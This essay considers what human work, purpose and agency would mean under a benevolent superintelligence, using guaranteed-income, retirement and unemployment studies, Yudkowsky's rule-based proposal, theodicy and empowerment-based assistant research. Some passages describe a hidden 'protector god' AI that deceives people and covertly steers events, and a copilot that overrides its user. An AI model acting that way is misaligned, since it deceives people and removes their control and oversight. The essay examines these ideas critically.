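What people might receive from a benevolent AI is more like a regular income than a jackpot. In a trial that the research organization OpenResearch ran in Illinois and Texas, two charities gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 randomly chosen people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the larger payment reduced the share of people in work by 3.9 percentage points and the time they worked by one to two hours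 a week. The partners of those who received it cut their hours by about as much.

On two randomly chosen days each month, participants used a phone app to record what they were doing in fifteen-minute steps. Recipients spent about 1.4 hours a week less on paid work, or twelve minutes a day. They used most of the extra time for leisure and some for travel other than commuting. The researchers could rule out even small increases in the time recipients spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but started no more businesses than the comparison group. The researchers found some signs that younger recipients studied more.

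The trial gives little support to the idea that people will fill free time with ambitious projects as soon as they can afford to, though twelve extra minutes of rest may be just what a tired parent needs. Recipients' well-being rose in the first year and then fell back to the level of the comparison group. The Editors' *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?* quotes a companion paper that found no improvement in physical health and no lasting improvement in mental health. *New Research*, a page by Sarah Miller, one of the economists who ran the trial, mentions some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important.

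The Swedish winners stayed satisfied for a decade, perhaps because most still had much of the prize money. The Americans spent nearly all of each payment and knew the payments would stop.

Americans still disagree about whether such payments discourage work. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed incomes, concludes from more than 40 pilot schemes that cash strengthens employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reviews the 30 randomized pilots with published employment results. On average the share of people in work rose by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest pilots it fell by 3.2. The large trials deserve more weight, because half of the 30 had 151 recipients or fewer, and pilots typically lost more than a third of their participants before the end.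 Even the large trials cannot show what people would do if they never had to earn again, because people whose payments will stop in a year or two have good reason to keep their jobs.

### Retirement

Most retired people have left work for good. But illness often makes people retire, so retirees would be in worse health than workers of the same age even if retirement did them no harm. Economists avoid this problem by using pension rules. Americans can start to draw Social Security, the state pension, at 62, but their health does not usually change on that birthday. If people just over 62 differ sharply from people just under 62, the likely reason is the pension or the retirement it pays for.

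Earlier studies had found that retired people had a weaker sense of purpose than people who still worked. Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans (2021) used pension ages to isolate the effect of retirement on 8,113 Americans, and found that retiring increased their sense of purpose. The gain came mainly from poorer people who had left jobs they disliked.

Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore (2018) used records of every death in the United States to show that men's death rate jumps by about 2% just after they turn 62. Only about one man in ten stops working at that point, so if retirement explains the whole jump, it must raise the death rate of those men by about a fifth. The change for women was smaller and uncertain. Fitzpatrick and Moore link the increase to retirement and the changes in habits that follow it, though the pension available at 62 also gives men money to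 spend on things that are bad for them.

Both findings may be right, since a man can enjoy a new sense of purpose and also drink more. Mattia Filomena and Matteo Picchio (2023) collected 275 estimates of retirement's effect on health from 85 articles. Retirement improved health in 28% of the estimates, damaged it in 13%, and had no clear effect in most of the rest. After they adjusted for journals' tendency to publish striking results, the average effect was small and barely distinguishable from zero.

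An average near zero can result from large effects in opposite directions. In Austria, Andreas Kuhn, Jean-Philippe Wuellrich and Josef Zweimüller studied a rule that let manual workers in some regions leave work up to three and a half years early. Early retirement raised men's chance of dying before 67 by 2.4 percentage points. In the Netherlands, Hans Bloemen, Stefan Hochguertel and Jochem Zweerink (2017) studied civil servants who unexpectedly got the chance to retire early. Early retirement lowered the men's chance of dying within five years by 2.6 percentage points. The two groups had different jobs, incomes and habits, and the Austrian men who retired early had more heart disease.

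The effects of retirement also depend on the job people leave. Hugo Westerlund and colleagues (2009) followed more than 14,000 employees of the French national gas and electricity company. The share who rated their health as poor fell from 19.2% in the year before retirement to 14.3% in the year after. People with bad working conditions improved most, while those with high-status, undemanding and satisfying jobs did not improve. Retirement seems to have helped these workers largely by ending unpleasant work, whereas a superintelligence that took over everyone's work would end pleasant jobs too.

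The effect of retirement also depends on whether people chose it. Using German surveys, Eric Bonsang and Tobias Klein (2012) found that people who chose to retire were about as satisfied with their lives afterwards as before, because they enjoyed their free time enough to make up for the lower income. People who had to retire became less satisfied. A lawyer who has lost her last client to an AI that outperforms everybody may feel that she had little choice about retiring, even though nobody forced her to stop practising.

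Some evidence also suggests that retired people's minds get less exercise. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis (2010) found that people in their early sixties did worse on memory tests in countries where more people that age had retired. They used differences in pension rules to argue that retirement was the cause, though countries differ in many other ways.

### Aristocrats and heirs

A retired bricklayer had forty years of work to make friends, form habits and earn a reputation. Children who grew up with a benevolent AI might never have a job to retire from, and in that respect they would be more like aristocrats than retirees.

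The American economist Thorstein Veblen described the upper classes in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). By leisure he meant time spent unproductively, even if it was busy. He argued that upper classes had always avoided useful labour but kept government, war, religious office and sport for themselves. This showed other people that they were rich enough to waste time. He thought perfect manners and a knowledge of dead languages were valued partly because they took years to acquire and earned nothing. He tells of a French king who sat too close to the fire and let himself be burned because the servant whose job was to move his chair was absent.

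If Veblen is right, aristocratic leisure was satisfying partly because other people had to work. Hunting on a weekday set a duke apart from his tenants, who could not take the day off. If an AI freed everyone from work, leisure would no longer be a mark of rank, and people who wanted to feel superior would have to find some other way.

Veblen was writing satire as well as economics, and he underrated how much of aristocrats' work was necessary. An eighteenth-century English squire sat as a magistrate, managed his estate, and might serve in Parliament, which didn't pay its members until 1911. He didn't need to work for money, but somebody had to try poachers and repair the county's bridges.

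Tocqueville thought the French nobility had lost this function. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), he argued that royal officials had taken over the government of the countryside while the nobles kept their tax exemptions, and that peasants hated the nobles more because they had privileges without duties. Later historians have found that he exaggerated. William Beik, for example, showed that Louis XIV ruled Languedoc by sharing power and tax money with the local nobles.

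Women of the same classes often had much less to do. Florence Nightingale, the daughter of a rich landowner, spent her twenties begging her parents to let her become a nurse. In "Cassandra", an essay she wrote in 1852, she complained that women had passion, intellect and moral activity but no place in society where they could use them. She asked readers to imagine grown men sitting round a drawing-room table all morning doing embroidery. She was desperate despite her wealth, servants and affectionate family. But she knew that sick people needed nurses and that her family was keeping her from useful work, whereas under a benevolent AI the hospitals would not need her.

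In "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren" (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would be so rich that they would have to learn to live without economic necessity. He expected them to find this hard, though he thought a fifteen-hour working week might postpone the problem for a while. The rich already lived this way, he wrote, and most of those with "an independent income but no associations or duties or ties" had failed disastrously at it. He also mentioned the wives of prosperous men, who no longer had to cook, clean and mend but could find nothing more amusing to do.

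This was Keynes's impression, and he had no figures. One counterexample among his own friends was Virginia Woolf, who had inherited money from an aunt. A year earlier, she had argued in *A Room of One's Own* that a woman needed £500 a year and a room with a lock to write fiction. Keynes's qualification is more interesting than his verdict, because he blamed the failure on a lack of duties and ties as well as on wealth. Woolf had a husband, a publishing house and friends who gave her frank opinions of her books.

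The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie thought large inheritances deadened the talents and energies of sons. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen (1993) used American tax records to test whether heirs stopped working. A single person who inherited about $150,000 was roughly four times as likely to leave the labour force as one who inherited less than $25,000. Most heirs kept working, and the records do not show whether those who stopped let their talents go to waste, as Carnegie feared, or used them in unpaid work such as restoring church organs.

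In "My Last Five Years of Work" (2024), Avital Balwit, then 25 and working at Anthropic, wrote that the next three years might be the last in which she had a job. She was fairly hopeful that people with enough money could live well without employment. The experience of aristocrats and heirs partly supports her, since many of them did, but they seem to have done best when they also had something to look after.

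### The unemployed of Marienthal

In 1929 the textile mill at Marienthal, a village near Vienna, began to close, and soon about three-quarters of the families were living on unemployment relief. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described what followed in *Marienthal* (1933). The men now had the whole day free, but they did less with their free time than when they had jobs. One man who filled in a timetable of his day wrote, for most of the morning, only that meanwhile it had become noon. Political clubs lost members, and loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them.

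Jahoda and her colleagues watched people walk down the main street. The men walked slowly and kept stopping, while the women hurried because they still had meals to cook and children to wash. The researchers remarked that the women were unpaid rather than unemployed. The women were tired and poor, but other people still needed them.

Poverty explains a good deal of the men's listlessness. The researchers sorted 100 families by state of mind and called 16 unbroken, 48 resigned, 11 desperate and 25 apathetic. The unbroken families, who were the least hungry, had an average of 34 schillings a month for each adult or the equivalent, while the resigned had 30, the desperate 25 and the apathetic 19. A benevolent AI would presumably feed everyone, so Marienthal may be a poor guide to life under its care.

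Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of work from those of the money it brings. In refugee camps in Bangladesh, where people had very little to do, they randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to a job, weekly cash of the same value, or a comparison group. The job improved psychological well-being substantially more than the cash did. When the researchers offered the employed group the chance to keep working for a time without pay, 66% were willing. So work can be worth having for reasons other than the wage, at least where people have so few alternatives.

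In 2020 the Austrian authorities began to offer a job to every long-term unemployed person in the municipality that includes Marienthal. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner compared people who started at once with people who had to wait a few months. Those with jobs had more structure in their day, more contact with others and a stronger sense of shared purpose, but their physical health was no better. They also had higher incomes, so unlike the refugee study, this one does not separate the effect of work from the effect of money.

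Unemployment hurts partly because people feel they ought to be working. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed unemployed Germans who reached retirement. The retirees' life satisfaction rose substantially when they became pensioners, even though they had no job before or after. Pensioners, unlike the unemployed, are not expected to work. If nobody had to work, nobody would need to feel ashamed of not working, which supports Balwit's hopes. But losing the shame would not give people a purpose, which the unemployed men of Marienthal also lacked.

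### What all of them kept

The bus driver with $20 million no longer needed his wages, but his passengers still needed a driver, and somebody else would have had to take the route if he had stayed at home. The squire was similarly useful through his bridges, the pensioner to her grandchildren, and Woolf to her readers. These people no longer needed to work, but their world still ran on other people's work, and they could contribute whenever they liked, as the volunteers in the Baltimore schools did. Unlike a lottery win, a superintelligence would remove the chance to be useful as well as the need to earn.

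The heirs we remember are also a misleading sample. Charles Darwin never needed a salary, and he spent eight years studying barnacles before he published *On the Origin of Species*. His neighbours who spent those years drinking and shooting partridges left fewer letters for historians to read. Unhappy heirs who ruined themselves spectacularly are remembered too. The most informative cases would be people who lived quietly on a private income and were neither brilliant nor scandalous, but most of them are missing from the historical record.

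Each of the five losses has a partial precedent. Poor families have felt the link between effort and income weaken when their benefits shrank as they earned more. The American government tested such payments in four experiments between 1968 and 1980. But the families still kept some of each dollar they earned, and the arrangement affected only their money and did not determine whether their marriages lasted or their children learned to read.

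Many people have lost abilities through leisure, but no whole society has lost its practical skills because something else took care of everything. Veblen's king could not, or would not, move his own chair, but his servants could. Some retired people's memories seem to get worse sooner than they would have at work, but younger workers still know how to do what the retirees have forgotten.

Far more people have lived under rulers they could not remove than have won lotteries, but nobody has lived under a ruler that needed nothing from anyone. Slaves, serfs and the subjects of absolute kings depended on someone else's goodwill, but masters needed their slaves to work, and kings needed soldiers and tax collectors, who could desert. The French Revolution in 1789 showed how much Louis XVI's power depended on other people's cooperation.

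Effort has at times lost its point for some people. The wealthy wives Keynes described had no meals to cook, and the Nightingales had no use for another embroidered cushion. Lottery winners lost one reason to work but usually kept several others. All of these people could have found practical tasks that still needed doing, if their families and the customs of the time had let them. In Bostrom's post-instrumental condition, no such tasks would remain.

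Some people have had nobody who needed them. The widower on his smallholding is imaginary, but many real people are like him, and some of the men in Marienthal must have felt unneeded when they came home late to a dinner their wives had managed without them. They suffered this individually or as single villages, while people elsewhere still needed each other. A young man from Marienthal could at least hope to find work in another town.

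## Worlds run by better rules instead of constant intervention

In Yudkowsky's main proposal for a kind superintelligence, the AI would change the rules everybody lives under, such as the rule that people grow old, and then leave individual lives alone. This would improve nearly everything about the world, but people could still predict how their choices would affect their lives, and they would still have to act for themselves. A young man who left Marienthal to look for work already lived this way. He knew roughly what to expect, since learning a trade would improve his chances and nobody would guarantee him a job whether he learned one or not.

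Yudkowsky modeled this on the law. Many courts follow *stare decisis*, the principle that judges should decide new cases as earlier judges decided similar ones. Yudkowsky had disliked his Orthodox Jewish schooling, which taught that medieval rabbis were always wiser than modern ones, and he had assumed stare decisis was the same kind of deference to the past. *Free to Optimize* describes his surprise on learning the usual rationale, which is that people can't safely sign a contract unless they know how a court will read it. Judges who ignored precedent and sought the best result in each case might do more good in some cases, but they would make it harder for everyone else to plan.

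People would plead with an AI that granted individual requests. If it instead gave them a world with "improved rules" that were stable and easy to understand, they could work out for themselves how to get what they wanted. People pray to a god because it might make an exception for them, but gravity makes no exceptions, so people have studied it and learned to fly. Yudkowsky had yet to think of a form of help "less poisonous to human beings" than such rules. Similarly, one commenter would much rather have a fixed weekly government benefit than an official who decides how much money would be good for him.

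### Where the rules would come from

Before the post, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that an AI should choose "a small set of universal background rules" instead of perfecting every detail of people's lives. He meant something like laws of nature, not regulations. One current rule is that people grow weaker and sicker with age and then die, which he called the diametric opposite of what he would prefer. People should be able to understand and predict how the new rules work, and the rules should be few enough to learn in a reasonable time.

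Most of the essay is about what the AI should aim at. A person's *extrapolated volition* is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish they were. If Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his extrapolated volition is for box B. The AI would estimate this volition for everyone alive and act only where the results agreed, which is why Yudkowsky called the combined volition *coherent*. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, gives an example. Nearly everyone would object to an AI that turned them into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so it should not intervene there.

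Yudkowsky expected people to want "emergency first aid" from the AI, but not to want it to do humanity's work or decide humanity's future. Where the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI should keep the options open and wait.

He chose not to propose writing the background rules into the AI, although he thought they would make a nice place to live. The rules were his own guesses, each would make the program more complicated, and a rule built in at the start may be very hard to remove. If people wanted such rules, an AI that could work out their wishes would arrive at them by itself. He also thought the subject was too much fun. Anyone who wanted to argue on his mailing list about what sort of world the AI would create first had to donate $10 to his institute for 48 hours of discussion.

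He returned to the idea in December 2008, during a long public argument with Robin Hanson. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he said that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He hoped for an AI that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanish when people no longer needed it. He repeated that this was one man's hope and that he had no right to program it in. He also rejected the charge that he wanted a god to rule over everyone, saying that anyone who called such a world the work of a god should call ageing and death the work of a malevolent one.

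Hanson answered that an AI built to follow everyone's considered wishes would still be following its builders' wish for such an AI, and that many people would see the project as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that someone who cuts a pie into equal shares is not morally equivalent to someone who takes it all, even if both are doing what they want. This answers the charge of selfishness, but not the objection of someone who never agreed to let Yudkowsky divide the pie.

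### A fall, a failure and a divorce

Suppose the AI has set its rules, and nobody ages or dies in accidents any more. Hana is 140 and as fit as she was at 30. Tiny machines repair her body and everybody else's as they wear out, and she rarely thinks about them. The AI designed the machines once and takes no further part.

Hana runs a small theatre with her husband, Joel. One night he falls ten metres from the lighting rig. The AI doesn't catch him, and it didn't tighten the loose bolt the day before. He breaks both legs and is in a lot of pain, but the machines keep him alive and his bones heal within three weeks, as anyone's would.

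Then audiences start to prefer the theatre across the river. The AI doesn't send Hana customers or improve her scripts. Hana's theatre closes, and she loses a building she loved and eleven years of work. She still has food and a home, because one rule guarantees them to everyone. The guarantee is low, unlike the million-dollar top-up, so whether she has a theatre depends on her plays. She can find out what went wrong and try again.

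Joel, meanwhile, has fallen in love with someone else. The AI could dull his feelings, or find the other woman an irresistible job in another city, but it does neither. He leaves Hana, and she is miserable.

The physicist Max Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, describes a quite different AI. His "protector god" makes people happier while letting them feel in control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. In the 1930s it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It could prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that people would attribute to luck, and give people ideas for useful inventions while they sleep. Hana's protector god might put a newspaper critic in a good mood on her opening night and make the other woman miss a train. Hana would believe that she had saved her theatre and her marriage, and she would be as deceived as the novelist whose sales an AI had arranged.

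In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), a sceptic called Philo asks why God doesn't give useful fleets a fair wind, or improve the emperor Caligula with a few small touches to his brain in infancy. Philo argues that no one would notice such interventions and the world would be much happier. He takes their absence as a reason to doubt that the world's maker is good.

Tegmark admits that his AI would have to let some preventable suffering happen, or people would become suspicious. He compares it to the codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game*, who know where German submarines will attack but save only some of the ships, to protect their secret. People would also have to do without most of the AI's technology, since they could use only what they could reinvent and understand. An AI that works through public rules has no secret to protect, so it never has to allow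 suffering for that reason.

Tegmark's AI is better at dealing with Hitler, though, because a rule that applies to everybody can't single out one dangerous man. If the rules prevented people from dying of wounds, a dictator would have less to threaten them with, but he could still imprison them, and in a world without ageing their imprisonment could last a very long time.

### Locks on dangerous choices

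The rules must also cover what people can do to themselves. In John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age* (2002), superintelligent machines will give an adult almost anything, including surgery on his own mind, as long as he harms only himself. A father warns his son that one rash moment can destroy a person's memory or judgment, and that nobody else will be allowed to intervene. Yudkowsky's post *Devil's Offers* (December 2008) calls this the great flaw in an otherwise shining utopia, because people would have to resist overwhelming temptation every day of their lives.

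He suggested that the AI should give less help the more dangerous the act. A man who wanted to rewire his own pleasure centres could do it, but he would have to learn neuroscience and build the equipment himself. For the most dangerous acts, he would have to make the scientific discoveries too, because the AI might forbid standard textbooks in that field. With luck, learning enough to do it would also make him wise enough to decide against it. Nature already limits people in this way. Someone who studies hard can build a spaceship, but a six-year-old can't leave the atmosphere with string and cardboard.

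These locks test for talent, which is a poor guide to judgment. A brilliant neuroscientist in despair might open one in a year, while a sensible gardener never could. The first person to make the discovery could also tell everyone else how to open the lock. Yudkowsky accepted that the AI might have to keep such "spoilers" out of public discussion, but an AI that stopped scientists from publishing would no longer resemble an impersonal law of nature like gravity. A lock that required scarce materials would hold better than one that required a discovery, because materials can't be shared by talking about them.

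One commenter pointed to another device in Wright's novel, the "Werewolf Contract". People who know their own weaknesses appoint someone who may use force to keep them away from a temptation. This lets people choose their own restraints, but it protects only those with the foresight to sign. If anyone else asked for help, the AI would sometimes have to refuse.

### Could anyone learn the rules?

"Nobody dies in an accident" is easy to remember but harder to apply. Suppose a drunk driver hits a cyclist, two men fight a duel, or a climber deliberately lets go of the rope. If the rule covers accidents but not deaths that people choose, the AI has to read the climber's mind to know that the act was deliberate. Another commenter on *Free to Optimize* feared that improved rules would turn out like this, so complicated that only an intelligent being could apply them. People would then live under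 an alien mind disguised as a law of nature. The commenter thought they might be better off if it seemed like a person, because people have a lot of practice predicting one another.

Yudkowsky answered that a rule can be simple for people even if the process behind it is not. A judge's reasoning is far more complicated than Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism in a few lines, but most people find the judge easier to predict because they can imagine the case and reason about it in much the same way. An AI that understood people could choose rules that they would find simple, even if the process behind those rules was very strange.

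This works well for rules about bodies. Joel doesn't need to know how the machines mend a bone, only that bones mend in three weeks. Rules about intentions, promises or fairness are much more like law, which has a poor record here. Yudkowsky thought that one person should be able to read all the laws in a month, and that modern legal systems failed this test. Someone replied that laws simple enough for ordinary people will always be ambiguous, so somebody must interpret them. Medieval Iceland had so little law that an official recited a third of it aloud each summer, yet the sagas are full of Icelanders arguing about what it meant. The AI would therefore do better to limit its rules to things like disease and injury, and let people make their own laws about contracts and divorce.

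### Choosing rules and choosing lives

Suppose the AI can foresee how everyone's life would go under each set of rules. If broken bones mend in three weeks, Joel falls in love with the physiotherapist who teaches him to walk again. If they mend in two, he never meets her and stays with his wife, Hana. An AI that knew this and set the healing time at three weeks seems to have chosen the divorce. One of Yudkowsky's readers wanted "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme the FAI [Friendly AI] dreams up".

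But the AI couldn't arrange many lives in this way. Suppose it can choose from about a million sets of rules, and any change in the rules disrupts private life so much that whether each marriage lasts is effectively a coin toss. Twenty marriages can last or fail in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations, so the AI can expect to find about one set of rules that gives all twenty couples the outcome it wants. Every other marriage would be left to chance. To fix one yes-or-no outcome for each of eight billion people, the rules would have to be at least eight billion binary digits long, about as much text as a thousand long novels, and no one could learn them. So if people insist on rules they can learn, they also limit how finely an AI could use the rules to steer them.

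Yudkowsky applied similar arithmetic to the programmers. If their first design failed, he would let them try up to three designs in total. He counted this as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, because the base-2 logarithm of 3 is about 1.6.

The limit applies only to particular lives. An AI could still knowingly bring about a world with many climbers and few chess players by making bones mend quickly. Twenty people are also enough to matter if they are, for example, the leaders of the largest countries. The AI could reduce this worry by choosing the rules on broad grounds, such as how many people would be destitute, without checking whose theatre would close. *Free to Optimize* hints at this when one of its imaginary speakers accepts help from an AI that has "predicted the final outcome in less detail". Parliaments do something similar when they raise a speed limit. They know roughly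 how many more people will die, but not who, and nobody thinks they have chosen the victims.

### The problem of evil

Parliaments are still accountable for the number of deaths, and an AI would be accountable for Hana's misery, since it could have prevented it. Theologians have faced a larger version of this problem for centuries. In *The Problem of Evil*, the philosopher John Hick presents the dilemma that a perfectly loving God would want to abolish evil and an all-powerful God could, yet evil exists.

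Hick's own answer was that God made the world as a place of "soul-making", where unfinished people become good by freely meeting real difficulties. In *Extract 1*, a passage reprinted on a teaching website, he imagines a world from which God has removed all possibility of pain. A murderer's knife turns to paper, another million dollars appears in a robbed bank's safe, and a climber who falls floats gently to the ground. Hick argued that nobody in such a world could be brave or generous, because nobody would be in danger or in need. There could be no science either, because the way nature works would keep changing to keep people safe. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's case against a meddling AI, although Hick was explaining why God does not meddle.

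Richard Swinburne, another British philosopher, thought that people need serious responsibility for one another. In *The Existence of God* (1979), he wrote that if God let people do only minor harm, they would live in "a world where things matter, but not very much". He compared such a God to an over-protective parent. Swinburne also argued that people learn from natural evils. If nobody had ever found out from someone's death which berries are poisonous, people could not choose between poisoning a neighbour and protecting him.

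The American philosophers Madden and Hare accused Hick of several fallacies, one of which they called "all or nothing". Hick compared the present world with one where nothing could hurt anyone, as though those were God's only options. Hana's world is another. Bones there heal at the same rate for everyone, so the laws of nature have no exceptions and physicists can study them. Joel can be brave on the lighting rig, because a fall would still hurt him badly. Hick's argument gives an AI a reason to keep nature regular and to leave people some real difficulties, but no reason to keep cancer.

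Brian Earp similarly argues in *God and the Problem of Evil* that soul-making explains why there is some evil but not why there is this type or this much. Smallpox killed babies who had no time to develop a character. William Rowe's best-known example is a fawn that burns in a forest fire and takes days to die, with nobody there to learn anything from it. Hick replied that the mystery of seemingly pointless suffering itself helps to form people's souls, because if all suffering visibly did the sufferer good, nobody would feel pity or hurry to help. EBSCO's *Evil and the God of Love by John Hick*, a summary of his main book on the subject, objects that someone would still have to weigh that benefit against the harm the suffering does. Swinburne's point about knowledge has a simpler answer, at least for an AI, which could just tell people which berries to avoid.

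These defences are weaker for an AI than for God. Hick says in *Evil and the Infinite Future Good* that a Christian theodicy has to take seriously a life beyond the grave, where suffering gives way to joy. An AI could not promise that to a child who had already died. Swinburne thought that God may let some people suffer for the good of others because God gave them their lives, somewhat as parents have rights over their children, but an AI gave no one life. A benevolent AI also could not appeal to mystery, since people could ask it for its reasons. It would arrive in a world already full of disease, so it would be more like a doctor than a creator, and no one would forgive a doctor for withholding antibiotics to improve a patient's character.

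The AI has the advantage that it can ask people what they want, whereas on Hick's and Swinburne's accounts God consulted nobody before making the world. If adults who understood the alternatives wanted to keep a world where marriages can fail, the AI would have a better reason to leave Hana's marriage alone than either philosopher could give. Their agreement would not bind children born later, and even reaching it could be dangerous. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose people bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Suppose 1% of them would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as the best future is good. If the best future is worth 1, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to an ordinary person. Ordinary people would then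 accept almost any deal to avoid the lottery, so the cruel 1% could demand practically everything in return for agreeing to one.

Yudkowsky has little patience with theodicy. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he complains that nobody explains why Aslan went away and left Narnia to the White Witch, who imposed a hundred years of winter and tyranny. "Kind of an awful thing to do, wouldn't you say?" An AI that set up its rules and then left would be doing much the same, unless those rules could stop a tyrant. Its departure could be safe only once people were able to stop one themselves. Until then, it might have to stay on as a version of what Tegmark calls a "Gatekeeper", an AI that interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from building a rival superintelligence. This version would also have to stop tyrants.

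In *Serious Stories* (January 2009), Yudkowsky made himself consider whether a life without any pain would lack something. He proposed removing only the intolerable pain, leaving a world with broken legs and perhaps broken hearts, "but no broken people". *31 Laws of Fun* adds that penalties should be proportionate to mistakes. Someone who touches a hot stove might get a painful blister, but nobody should spend the rest of their life in a wheelchair because they glanced away for two seconds. By this standard, Joel's fall should hurt but not kill him.

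The standard is less helpful in Hana's case. She made no mistake, so her grief isn't a penalty that could be proportionate or disproportionate. It comes from having loved someone who was free to leave. Grief like hers sometimes breaks people, and a rule for everyone can't single out those people beforehand. Yudkowsky concluded that he didn't know whether to keep heartbreak at all. He pointed out that a child who had never known a world with cancer or slavery would not feel that things had already changed enough, and might see heartbreak as the next evil to get rid of.

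If the AI doesn't know either, it has some reason to leave heartbreak in place for now. People who still suffer from it can abolish it later, whereas people who had never felt it would be unlikely to vote to bring it back. But Hana and others like her would keep suffering in the meantime.

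## Assistants built to leave people room to act

Rules for the whole world can leave Hana's marriage and theatre to her, but they don't settle what an assistant should do when she asks for help with her next play. It could write the play for her, or look up what gaslight cost in 1880 and leave the ending to her. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar choice. When heavy objects block someone's way down a hallway, a robot could carry her to the other end or move the objects so that she can walk.

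Researchers have mostly tried to build helpful machines that infer a person's goal from her actions and then help her achieve it. If a robot guesses the wrong goal, it will help her towards that instead. Du and colleagues wanted robots to increase people's control over their surroundings without guessing their goals. They used a measure called *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005.

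### Control in bits

Empowerment is the most information that a person's actions can carry about the resulting state of the world. It is the maximum of I(A; S′) over p(a), where A is the action, S′ is the resulting state, and p(a) is the probability of each action. I(A; S′) equals H(S′) − H(S′|A), the uncertainty about the resulting state before you know the action minus the uncertainty that remains once you know it. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit.

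Suppose Hana is in a hall with four doors to four different rooms. If she picks a door at random, a friend outside has 2 bits of uncertainty about which room she is in, because all four are equally likely. Telling him which door she took removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If a helper decides that the library is the best room and makes every door lead there, the friend knows where she is without hearing about the door, and her empowerment is 0. If another helper instead adds four doors to four more rooms, she can reach eight rooms and her empowerment is 3 bits. If the new doors all led to the library, it would still be 2 bits.

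Hana has fewer bits if the doors are unreliable. If each of the original four doors leads to its own room nine times in ten, and otherwise to one of the other three rooms at random, she has about 1.37 bits. If every door leads to a random room, she has 0 bits, because she may end up in any of the four rooms but has no control over which.

The million-dollar top-up is like the helper who sends everyone to the library, but with the flat grant, your work still predicts your total as well as it did before. Empowerment therefore roughly measures how much results depend on what a person does.

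### Helpers that clear the way

In one of Du and colleagues' tests, a simulated person tried to reach a square on a grid while four blocks hemmed her in. The robot could move the blocks but didn't know which square she wanted. When it tried to guess, treating every square as a possible goal, she got there only half the time. Sometimes the robot put a block on her goal square, and she stood next to it and waited, which gave the robot no further evidence of where she wanted to go. When the robot instead maximized her empowerment, she got there every time.

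However, when the guessing robot had only two goals to choose between, one of them correct, it also succeeded every time, and the person it was helping needed about 2.6 steps instead of 4.8. A superintelligence would seldom have to guess what people want, so uncertainty about their goals would give it little reason to leave them in control. It would have to value their control for some other reason.

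Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to play a computer game that involved landing a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could change their commands but couldn't see the flags. Players succeeded 17% of the time with a copilot trained only to land successfully, and 33% of the time with one that also earned a bonus for keeping the craft controllable. The bonus was an easily computed substitute for empowerment, based on how widely the craft's final positions varied over ten random continuations. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a hovering craft can still reach many positions and a landed one can't.

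Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the method work in more complicated settings. They measured how much a person's actual behaviour affects the future, instead of the most that any behaviour could affect it. They tested their helper with a simulated cook in the cooking game Overcooked. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored about 91 points, against 69 with a helper that acted at random and 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's aims. In another kitchen, the helper followed the cook's lead. It waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full and finishing that soup might have looked more efficient.

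They also proved that high empowerment guarantees a certain level of average success over a long enough time horizon. The proof assumes that a person's possible aims are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Real people want a few things badly and are indifferent to most of the rest, so the guarantee may not help someone with a particular ambition. The experiments included no human players.

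*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming assistants, which suggest code while a person types. Its assistant learned from existing programs. A language model estimated how predictable the text was after a random point in each program, and the assistant learned to write only as far as it stayed predictable. It would finish a routine line, then stop where the programmer had a decision to make.

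Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one on programming problems without knowing which was which, and 78% said they would rather use the one that stopped early. It made fewer suggestions per person (about 208, compared with 333), and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% for the ordinary assistant, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The study was small and used competition-style problems, but it suggests that people can like an assistant partly because it does less.

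Predictability is an imperfect guide to which decisions a person should make. The name of a variable may be hard to predict but make no difference. A tired engineer may predictably say "yes" to deleting a database, and the deletion could ruin the company. The rule would also leave people less to do as the assistant got better at prediction. A superintelligence that could foresee the whole of Hana's third act would treat it as routine and write it for her.

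### Options nobody wants

Empowerment doesn't measure what the options are worth. Four broom cupboards would have added as much to Hana's total as four libraries. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can go to fewer places on holiday, and that nobody wants an assistant to discourage them from having a child for that reason. Marriage, a vow or ten years of medical training would raise the same problem, since committing to any of them means giving up other options.

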